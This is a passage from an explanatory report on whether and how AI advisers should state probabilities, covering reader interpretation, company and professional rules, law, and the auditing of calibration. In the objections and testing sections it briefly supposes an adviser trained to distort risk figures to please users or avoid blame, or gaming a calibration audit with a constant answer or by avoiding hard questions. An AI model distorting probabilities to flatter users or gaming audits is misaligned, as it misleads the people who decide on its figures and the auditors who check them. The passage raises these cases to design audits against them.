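| Range | There is a 60 to 80 percent chance that the parts will arrive by 31 March. | Readers disagree about what the range means. |
| Frequency | Of every 10 shipments like this one, about 7 arrive on time. | It requires a group of similar cases. |
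| Number on request | The parts will probably arrive by 31 March. (A link opens "70 percent".) | Many readers never open it. |
| Separate field | The buyer reads a sentence, and the ordering software receives 0.70. | The sentence and the field may disagree. |

A range can express the adviser's doubt about its own estimate, but people read ranges in different ways. Dhami and Mandel report that some people think the middle values are more likely than the ends, and others think all the values are equally likely. Some take the top of the range as the correct figure, while others base their decision on the bottom. In one study, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting was costly. A buyer who needs at least a 65 percent chance before starting production can act on "70 percent" but not on "60 to 80 percent".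 An adviser that wants to show its doubt should give its best estimate along with the range, and say what could change that estimate.

"7 in 10" is the same number as 70 percent, but it makes clear that the forecast refers to a group of cases. Yang and colleagues report that such counts can be more accurate than percentages for some readers. In a study of 187 people, counts led to more accurate estimates than words for two of four side effects and left people more satisfied. Counts suit side effects and late deliveries better than one-off events such as an election. For a one-off event, an adviser with a track record can still say that about 7 in 10 of the events it rates this way happen. It should also use the same second number when comparing risks, because people can react differently to "1 in 10" and "10 in 100".

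Giving the number only on request keeps the prose simple, but many readers will not ask for it. When Wintle and colleagues offered readers a link to definitions, more than half ignored it. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that asking a chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

Optional detail may be more useful when it includes advice on what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, explains the doubt and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who had limited capacity for checking, the tool made checking more efficient than plain confidence markers did. The study was small and did not compare words with numbers.

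When both a person and a program use an answer, it can be written in words with the probability in a separate field. The program can compare a probability such as 0.70 with its threshold or use it in further calculations, as *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out, while the person reads ordinary prose. Tao and colleagues used a simple version of this in their tests by asking models to return an answer and a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 in separate fields. The name "confidence score" can cause the same confusion that Warren and colleagues found in their interviews. A field called "probability of arrival by 31 March" would be clearer.

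A number in its own field can still be inaccurate, as the poor calibration of many of those scores showed. A review cited by Petridis and colleagues finds that the confidence models state is generally less reliable, and more prone to overconfidence, than confidence derived from their token probabilities. The developer can fill the field with a recalibrated probability instead of the model's stated number, then generate the sentence from the field so that the two agree.

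Eikema and colleagues suggest that models trained to give numbers could also choose words to suit each reader. For a buyer who takes "probably" to mean 85 percent, such a model could describe a 70 percent chance as "more likely than not". But it would first have to learn how that buyer understands each phrase, and for most decisions, showing the buyer the 70 percent would be simpler.

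## What are AI and human advisers told to do now?

The most detailed public instructions on how an AI adviser should express doubt come from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to use conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly asked for them. OpenAI has updated the document at least three times since, so this advice may be out of date.

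### When a model should mention doubt

As a rule of thumb, OpenAI told its models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model was to consider how unsure it was and how much harm a wrong answer could do. This is close to the threshold model of decisions. A firm that should buy flood protection when the chance of a flood is above 2 percent needs to hear about a 3 percent chance, even though the adviser is 97 percent sure that no flood will come.

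The rule of thumb covers only whether to mention doubt. If it also covered how to express doubt, advisers would have to give a percentage whenever the number could change the decision. The firm can't tell from "a flood is possible" whether the chance is above or below 2 percent.

The sample phrases came in three groups:

| Situation | Some of OpenAI's phrases |
|---|---|
| The model has no leading guess | "I don't know", "I'm not sure" |
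| It has a guess that could well be wrong | "I think", "I believe", "It might be" |
| The source of the doubt may matter | "If my calculations are correct", "If my information is up to date" |

The second group lists "I think" and "It might be" as interchangeable, although readers usually take "I think" to mean better than even odds and "might" to mean worse. The phrases in the third group give no probability, but unlike a bare percentage, they suggest what the user should check.

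OpenAI also treated needless hedging as a fault. One of its examples asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello". An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so OpenAI said a correct answer had "minor issues" if it added "If I remember correctly". For "gremlin", whose hash a model is unlikely to have memorised, the right response was to admit doubt and recommend a tool that computes the hash. OpenAI counted a wrong hash as a violation even when the model said "I believe", and as a worse violation when it didn't.

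OpenAI let models give a range for an uncertain quantity without being asked, but not a percentage for their own doubt. Asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, a model could answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127". The only reason in the passage for excluding percentages is that models should express uncertainty "naturally". Poor calibration would have been a stronger reason, though it would not apply equally to every model. In Tao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's percentages were more informative than its ordinary wording.

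The whole passage was a "guideline", the weakest of the Spec's five levels of instruction. A model may normally set a guideline aside because of the context, without an explicit request. The sentence on percentages was stricter because it required an explicit request. A user who wrote "I'll cancel the order if the risk is above 20 percent" had not strictly asked for a number, although the decision depended on one. Judging by Warren and colleagues' survey, few users are likely to ask. Developers could get probabilities more easily, by instructing the model to return one every time, for instance in a separate field for their software.

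### Confident and hedged answers

OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It added that models should respond to this ranking by using reasoning and tools to become more certain, not by hiding their doubts. For example, a model could search the web for the current population of Paraguay.

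The order doesn't settle how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much better each result is than the next. Suppose the five results are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected points are

- confident answer: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4
- hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- no answer: 0.

The model should then stay silent when its chance of being right is below 50 percent, hedge between 50 and 75 percent, and answer plainly above 75. If a confident wrong answer lost 2 points instead of 4, a plain answer would score 4p − 2 on average, where p is the chance of being right. That is more than a hedged answer would score whenever p is above 50 percent, so the model should never hedge. Both sets of points fit OpenAI's ranking.

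A model that follows the first set sends the user one of three messages and earns no points for distinguishing an 80 percent chance from a 99 percent chance. As a scoring rule, the points put all their weight on two decision thresholds, 50 and 75 percent, so they don't help a user who should act only above 90 percent. The middle estimate of rounding loss was also based on roughly three messages.

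### Does the advice against percentages still apply?

The August 18, 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning" models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The notes do not mention percentages.

A larger rewrite followed on October 29, when OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is retiring most of the detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice,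 and notes that guidelines are still weak defaults.

None of these accounts shows whether OpenAI dropped the advice on percentages as a matter of style or kept it as part of honesty. It is safest to cite the advice as the company's policy of October 2025.

If models should now write in the style users prefer, the default may need to change anyway, because people usually prefer to receive numbers. Newsroom America also describes new guidance on using conversations and memories to infer what a user wants, so a model following it could give percentages to someone who had asked for them before. Human agency, another of the five values, is people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It also favours numbers when the user knows the probability at which they would act and the model does not.

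### How closely the models follow OpenAI's instructions

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The company has also tried to measure the gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that researchers wrote to cover 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

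GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the tests and GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the comparison, scored 87 percent, but the 2-point difference could easily be chance. The highest-scoring model also graded the tests, which may have helped it. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by the importance of each test or by how often such situations arise.

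These figures are weak evidence of how models express doubt, because the tests average fewer than three conversations per point and the researchers give no separate result for uncertainty. A model can also follow an instruction to hedge without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones, as GPT-5 did in Tao and colleagues' tests.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's guidance is less specific. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty, to admit when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude should express uncertainty in words or numbers. This fits the contrast Mowshowitz draws between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

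Claude can therefore comply by answering either "probably" or "70 percent", as long as its confidence is justified. This lets it use the better format in each case, but compliance is harder to check than it would be under a rule requiring percentages, because testing calibration takes many answers with known outcomes.

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list harmful outputs to avoid and offer little guidance on how the app should express a probability.

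### Rules for human advisers

Organisations that employ human advisers have been more specific, and several of them attach numbers to their words.

| Rule | Who is bound | Numbers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence directive ICD 203 | Analysts in US intelligence agencies | Not required, but each term has an official range | Uneven |
| IPCC guidance of 2010 | Authors of the panel's reports | Preferred if the evidence is good enough | Wide use of the terms, with past complaints about confidence levels |
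| Rain forecasts | US National Weather Service forecasters | Standard | Routine, and easy to check against the weather |
| Side-effect bands | Companies that sell medicines in the European Union | A frequency range defines each band | High, because regulators approve the leaflets |

The intelligence directive requires analysts to use one of the official terms and explain the basis for their uncertainty, such as gaps in the information. Where appropriate, they should also identify developments that would change it. An AI adviser could do the same by writing, "There is a 70 percent chance that the parts will arrive on time, but a strike vote on Friday could change that." The directive allows analysts to use words without numbers, which is consistent with the agencies' long-standing worry that precise numbers imply too much rigour. Analysts do not always use the required terms, which were missing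 from the key judgments of the 2017 assessment of Russian interference.

IPCC authors use two scales. One describes confidence in a finding, based on the evidence and on how far experts agree. The other gives the likelihood of an outcome, with terms such as "likely". The 2010 guidance tells authors to use the likelihood scale only for findings they can quantify. When they have enough information, it recommends a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95 percent over any of the terms.

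The panel wrote that guidance after a critical review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The reviewers found that the 2007 report had expressed "high confidence" in statements that were vague or had little supporting evidence. A confidence scale cannot prevent this if nobody can say what would make the statement false.

The US National Weather Service goes furthest towards numbers. It has given the public percentages for rain since 1965. Its forecasters choose their words to match the percentage, using "slight chance" for 20 percent, "chance" for 30 to 50, and "likely" for 60 or 70. The percentage is defined as the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at any given point in the area during the forecast period. Chatbots often give a figure such as "85 percent" without defining it in this way.

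Rain is unusually well suited to numerical forecasts because forecasters predict it every day and soon learn whether they were right. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check such forecasts, and in the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that forecasters' rain probabilities were well calibrated. Numbers also suit the public because a farmer about to cut hay and a commuter choosing a coat need different levels of certainty, and no single word can guide both decisions.

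Medicine leaflets in the European Union combine words with numbers. Companies sort side effects by frequency into bands from "very common" (at least 1 in 10 patients) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000). Since patients badly overestimate risks from the words alone, the European Medicines Agency's leaflet template adds an explanation such as "may affect up to 1 in 10 people".

The explanation reduces interpretation loss but leaves the rounding loss. "Common" covers everything from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10. A patient who would accept a 5 percent risk of nausea but not a higher one cannot tell from the leaflet whether to take the drug, because the company may have measured the rate in its trials at 2 percent or at 9 percent.

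### What the law requires

British law requires doctors to disclose risks but does not require them to use numbers. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not told her about a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

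The test resembles OpenAI's rule of thumb because both depend on what would matter to the person deciding. The judges also held that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, since that depends on the patient's circumstances and on how bad the harm would be. This is a reason not to set one cut-off for every patient, but it doesn't justify withholding the figure, because a patient can hardly weigh a risk without some idea of its size.

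The EU's AI Act, the broadest law on AI so far, does not require AI systems to attach a probability or confidence level to each answer. Its closest provision covers "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Their providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this.

An overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute for a probability for each case. Suppose half of a diagnostic system's cases are easy and half are hard, and it is right in 99 percent of the easy ones and 81 percent of the hard ones, or 90 percent overall. A doctor who should order another test whenever the chance of an error is above 15 percent would order none if told only the overall figure. Given a probability for each patient, the doctor would order the test in every hard case.

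The United States appears to have no general rule that medical AI must state a probability, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can set conditions for a particular device when reviewing it. The FDA's 2022 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions gave developers a reason to leave probabilities out. Under that guidance, a program that showed a doctor the probability of a specific disease counted as a medical device, but one that only listed options for the doctor to consider could escape regulation if it met certain other conditions. The agency replaced the guidance with a looser version in January 2026.

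## When should an AI adviser be required to give a number?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor OpenAI's published instructions require a probability with each answer. Rules requiring it could range from mild versions that would do little harm anywhere to demanding versions that suit only some kinds of advice.

### Four possible duties

An AI adviser could be required to give a number by default, or only when a user asks for one. Its operator could be required to record a number for audit, whether or not the user sees it, or to publish a calibration record, which shows how often the events given each probability happened.

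| Duty | What it involves | Who is best placed to impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Number on request | The adviser states a probability when asked, or explains why it has no useful one | The developer, through the model's instructions |
| Number by default | The adviser states a probability in every answer of a certain kind | The organisation that deploys the adviser, or a professional body |
| Record for audit | The operator stores the probability, the exact claim and the date before anyone knows the outcome | The deploying organisation or a regulator |
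| Published calibration record | The operator reports forecasts and outcomes for each kind of question | A regulator, or a large customer as a condition of purchase |

The developer of a general model doesn't know which decisions its users face, so it is badly placed to decide when every answer must include a number. A hospital knows which decisions its staff face, and a college of radiologists could tell its members to use only software that reports probabilities. A regulator or a demanding customer will probably have to make developers publish their track records, because developers with poor ones won't volunteer them.

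Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that providers should have to estimate their models' uncertainty, and that doing so would help them comply with the AI Act. For high-risk systems, they propose that providers log the confidence of each prediction to meet the Act's article on record-keeping, and report calibration errors to meet its article on technical documentation. The Act's requirements are general and don't mention either measure.

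Some methods of measuring uncertainty combine the predictions of several models, typically five, which takes about five times as much computing. If developers use such methods in training, the extra computing could push a model over the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", which brings heavier obligations. A regulator could leave that computing out of the total so that developers aren't punished for measuring uncertainty. Asking a language model for a percentage takes much less computing, but the percentage may be of little use.

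### When a number is worth requiring

Higher stakes strengthen the case for a number, because the benefit of precision grows with the stakes while the effort of reading a percentage stays the same. The case is also stronger when the decision threshold is near 0 or 100 percent, where one phrase can cover a fivefold difference in risk. Repeated decisions strengthen it too, because small benefits add up and the numbers can be checked against the outcomes. If the output goes to another program, a number needs no interpretation, and the program can compare it with a threshold exactly.

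High stakes can justify requiring a number for a decision that someone makes only once, but they also make bad calibration more dangerous. The adviser therefore needs to have shown good calibration on the same kind of question, since skill in one subject may not carry over to another.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) shows how far wrong a capable model can be. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it put its chance of success at 50 percent or more. They removed those that were already settled or not stated clearly and faithfully, which left 87. The model's stated chances averaged 62 percent, but it settled only 9 of the 87, or 10 percent. If the chances of success that people require before acting were evenly spread,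 those who relied on the model's figures would lose at least 13 percent of what they had at stake.

The numbers still contained useful information. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use its ratings to decide what to try first, but shouldn't plan a year's work around them. With so few successes, even the ranking is uncertain, but a longer record would let the developer recalibrate the stated chances. Operators should therefore start recording numbers before they have to show them to users.

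A default number makes less sense in casual conversation, or when nobody can ever check the claim. If a chatbot says a reorganisation has a 70 percent chance of "improving the culture" of a company, no outcome can show whether it estimated that figure carefully or made it up. A user who still wants to know how confident the chatbot is can ask.

### A break-even calculation

Even a well-calibrated number can do harm if people misread it. Suppose it saves 1 percent of L, the loss at stake, for readers who understand it, and costs 5 percent of L for those who misread it, both compared with giving them a word. These figures are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. If a share m of readers misread the number, the average saving as a percentage of L is

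(1 − m) × 1 − m × 5 = 1 − 6m.

The number is worth giving as long as m is below one in six. More generally, if it benefits each person who understands it by g and harms each person who doesn't by h, the break-even value of m is g/(g + h). The other rows below are also assumptions.

| Saving if understood | Cost if misread | Break-even share of misreaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of L | 5% of L | 17%, or one in six |
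| 0.4% | 5% | 7% |
| 3% | 5% | 38% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

In practice, people seem to save at most about 0.4 percent when they get percentages instead of the official US terms. Someone whose threshold lies in the middle of the range for "likely" could save 3 percent.

The result depends heavily on how large the misreadings are. With evenly spread thresholds, a reader must be wrong by about 32 percentage points to lose 5 percent of L. Someone who mistook a 34 percent chance of failure for a 34 percent chance of success would be off by that much. Typical errors are smaller. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people who read a range were about 15 points from its midpoint on average. A rule should therefore focus on preventing large errors, above all by requiring the adviser to say which event the percentage refers to.

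Reading a number also takes a little time. If one reader in ten misreads it, the average saving is 0.4 percent of L (first row of the table). If the reading time is worth 10 cents to the reader, the number is worth giving only when more than $25 is at stake.

### A scan, a flood and a late parcel

Under these conditions, an AI adviser has different duties to a doctor deciding whether to order a test, a ministry planning for a rare disaster, and a chatbot user asking about a delayed parcel. The costs and probabilities in these examples are invented.

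| | Doctor | Ministry | Person awaiting a parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | High | Very high | Usually low |
| Decision threshold | 2% | 0.5% a year | Usually not extreme |
| Repeated decisions | Daily | Rare | Rare for the person, constant for the carrier |
| Output feeds a program | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Outcome | Known within months | May take more than a century to test | Known within days |
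| Evidence of calibration | The hospital can collect it | Only indirect | Easy for the carrier to collect |
| Suitable duties | All four, after testing | A default number with a range, and a record | A number on request |

Suppose the doctor must decide whether to scan patients for a blood clot in the lung. Missing a clot does 50 times as much harm as a scan, counting the scan's cost and side effects, so the doctor should scan anyone with more than a 2 percent chance of a clot. The AI adviser describes 1,000 patients as having "almost no chance" of a clot. Of these, 700 have a 1 percent chance and 300 have a 4 percent chance.

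Scanning every patient does as much harm as missing 20 clots, and scanning nobody misses 19. With a probability for each patient, the doctor can scan only the 300 at higher risk. Those scans do as much harm as 6 missed clots, and the doctor misses about 7 clots among the other patients, so the total harm is equal to about 13 missed clots. This is less harm than scanning everyone or nobody, so the probabilities help however the doctor would have read the phrase.

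Before showing its doctors these figures, the hospital should run the adviser in the background and compare its probabilities with what happens to patients. It has to include patients who weren't scanned, because doctors choose higher-risk patients for scans. It could, for instance, check whether the unscanned patients return with a clot within three months. If the probabilities prove accurate, the adviser could write "4 percent, above the 2 percent at which this hospital scans".

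The ministry's problem is harder to test. Suppose a catastrophic flood would cost $50 billion and protection costs $250 million a year, so protection is worth buying if the annual chance of a flood is above 0.5 percent. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, NATO's lowest term, "highly unlikely", covers everything below 10 percent, so the ministry needs a number to know whether the chance is above 0.5 percent. In expectation, buying protection wastes $150 million a year if the chance is 0.2 percent, and going without it loses a net $750 million a year if the chance is 2 percent.

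But it would take almost 150 years without a flood to reject an estimate of 2 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The adviser should therefore break its estimate into parts that people can check more often, such as the chance of extreme rainfall and the chance that a floodgate fails to close. It should also give a best estimate with its range. If it considers 0.2 percent and 2 percent equally plausible, its best estimate is 1.1 percent, and the ministry should buy the protection. The operator can publish a calibration record for rainfall and floodgates, but shouldn't present it as proof that the final figure is right.

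For most people waiting for a parcel, "It will probably come by Friday" is enough. A saving of 0.4 percent on a $20 gift is 8 cents, which is less than the assumed value of the time it takes to read the number.

The answer changes if the parcel contains a passport for a Saturday flight. If missing the trip would cost $1,000 and an emergency passport costs $200, the traveller should pay for the emergency passport when the chance of a late delivery is above 20 percent. Someone who explains this to a chatbot has in effect asked for a number. A general chatbot may know little about the carrier's delays and should say so. The carrier could count how many parcels at the same stage arrived by Friday.

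### Objections to a requirement

A rule can let advisers round their numbers, which addresses critics' worry that a required number will look more exact than the evidence allows. In its design guidance, Microsoft tells developers to match the precision of displayed numbers to the precision of the system's performance. An adviser with a short track record might round to the nearest 10 percentage points in the middle of the scale and use steps such as 1, 2 and 5 percent near the bottom, where ratios matter more.

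An AI adviser could also give a range. In two studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that statements that only acknowledged uncertainty made information seem less trustworthy than a numerical range did. Those studies were about published statistics, so the effect may differ for an AI's advice.

A developer might also distort the numbers. If people blame it for every missed disease, it could train its adviser to report a 10 percent risk where the evidence supports 2 percent. If it trains the adviser to win users' approval, the adviser might report whatever chance of success they hope to hear. Words allow the same distortions and make them harder to detect. Doctors, for example, sometimes say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. An auditor can check numbers against outcomes. Among 300 patients given a 10 percent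 risk, about 30 should have the disease, and finding only 6 would expose the exaggeration. Such audits deter distortion only if regulators and customers judge the developer on its whole record instead of its most embarrassing mistake.

Fear of blame may not be a good reason to avoid numbers. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) compared forecasters who had given a low chance to an event that then happened. Those who had used numbers kept the most credibility, whether they gave a single figure or a range. However, Collins and Mandel found that forecasters who say "unlikely" are seen as more credible than those who give a number when the event doesn't happen.

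Legal liability is a more serious concern for doctors. A lawyer could ask why a doctor sent a patient home when the AI had reported an 8 percent chance of a clot. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and 56 percent sided with the patient when the case didn't involve AI, compared with nearly three-quarters when an AI had found the bleeding.

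When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. This is some evidence that publishing an AI's error rate could protect doctors. But the experiment tested only an overall error rate, and a probability for the individual patient might hurt a doctor who ignored it. A hospital could reduce that risk by setting a threshold for action in advance, so that a doctor who follows it can explain the decision.

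People may also defer to a percentage because, as Collins and Mandel note, they can take precision as a sign of expertise unless they think it is unwarranted. A calibration record gives users a better basis for trust, but only if they see it, and many don't open optional links. Villavicencio and colleagues found that percentages can also make people check an AI's answers less. This is a good reason to delay a default number until the adviser has passed a test.

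Finally, a few percentage points rarely change what anyone should do. Friedman and colleagues reply that nobody can know in advance which decisions a few points will change. If users' decision thresholds are evenly spread, an error of 5 points changes the decision for one user in 20, who loses 2.5 percent of L on average. If 10,000 users each have $1,000 at stake, 500 choose wrongly and together lose $12,500. That could justify a duty that costs almost nothing per answer, but not an expensive audit. With thresholds near 0 or 100 percent and millions at stake, the same audit could easily save more than it costs.

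### Testing compliance

An auditor can check whether an adviser gives numbers by reading its answers, without waiting for outcomes. About 400 typical questions are enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share of answers that include a probability and name the event it refers to. To check for flattery, the auditor can ask each question twice, once as a user who hopes the answer is yes and once as a user who hopes it is no. The two probabilities should match, because the evidence is the same.

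Records need protection against later editing. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest in which each AI system submits a digital fingerprint of its forecasts, then reveals the forecasts only after the deadline. Software checks that they match the fingerprint. A hospital could similarly send a regulator a fingerprint of each day's records. Anyone can register for the contest, though, so a developer could enter under several names and advertise only the best record. To prevent this, a regulator would have to tie each record to a named product.

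Testing calibration takes many more cases, and how many depends on what the auditor wants to know. The calculations in the first two rows below use a 95 percent confidence interval and assume independent cases.

| What the auditor wants to find out | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|
| How often events given 70% happen, to within 5 points | 320 forecasts of about 70% |
| How often events given 2% happen, to within 1 point | 750 forecasts of about 2% |
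| Whether an adviser's Brier score beats the market's by 0.02 | 350 |
| Whether it beats the market's by 0.01 | 1,400 |
| Whether a medical model is calibrated across its whole range | 949 in one example |

The market figures come from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov and give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real advantage. The medical example comes from *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* by Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024). The paper simulated tests of a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assuming the model's probabilities were exactly right. With only 100 patients per test, luck alone made the observed frequency of deterioration among patients given a 90 percent risk vary from about 60 to 100 percent.

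With 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate, the results varied by 5 to 15 points over most of the scale. With 2,137 patients, they still varied by 5 to 10 points. Riley and colleagues doubt that such a small improvement would justify the extra cost. They advise that a test should at least be precise around the thresholds doctors use. For the blood-clot adviser, this means including many patients with risks near 2 percent, even if the test is then imprecise near 60 percent.

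Detecting a badly overconfident adviser can take fewer cases than confirming that an adviser is well calibrated. If the model's stated probabilities in the mathematics study had been right and the conjectures independent, it would have had less than one chance in a billion trillion of settling nine or fewer. A regulator could therefore start with about 100 cases to catch gross overconfidence, and require closer to 1,000 before letting a developer advertise good calibration.

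The auditor may also want to know how much money users could lose through miscalibration. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu et al., 2026) explains why the auditor can't estimate this from how much better users could have done by changing their response to each stated probability. If an adviser states 41.3 percent only once, the best response to it is always clear in hindsight. In one of the paper's examples, users of perfectly calibrated forecasts between one third and two thirds appear to lose at least a ninth of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, however many forecasts the auditor collects.

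One solution is to round the forecasts, so that each value comes up many times, and have users act on the rounded values. The error in the measured loss then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. The rounding can become finer as the record grows.

An adviser should not pass an audit on calibration alone. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which AI models wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later determined the answers, 29 percent of which were yes. An adviser could have passed a calibration test on these questions by saying "29 percent" every time. The auditor should therefore also report the Brier score and the share of questions the adviser declined to answer, since avoiding hard questions could improve its record.

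Such a system could supply enough cases for an audit of general forecasting. A check found four errors in its answers, but expert forecasters rejected 8 percent of a sample of its questions as badly flawed. The system can't supply cases about a hospital's patients or a carrier's parcels, so an operator in a specialised field would still have to collect its own. The operator would also have to test each new version of the model, because an update can change the probabilities. To save time, the operator could run the new version on stored cases whose outcomes the model can't know or look up.
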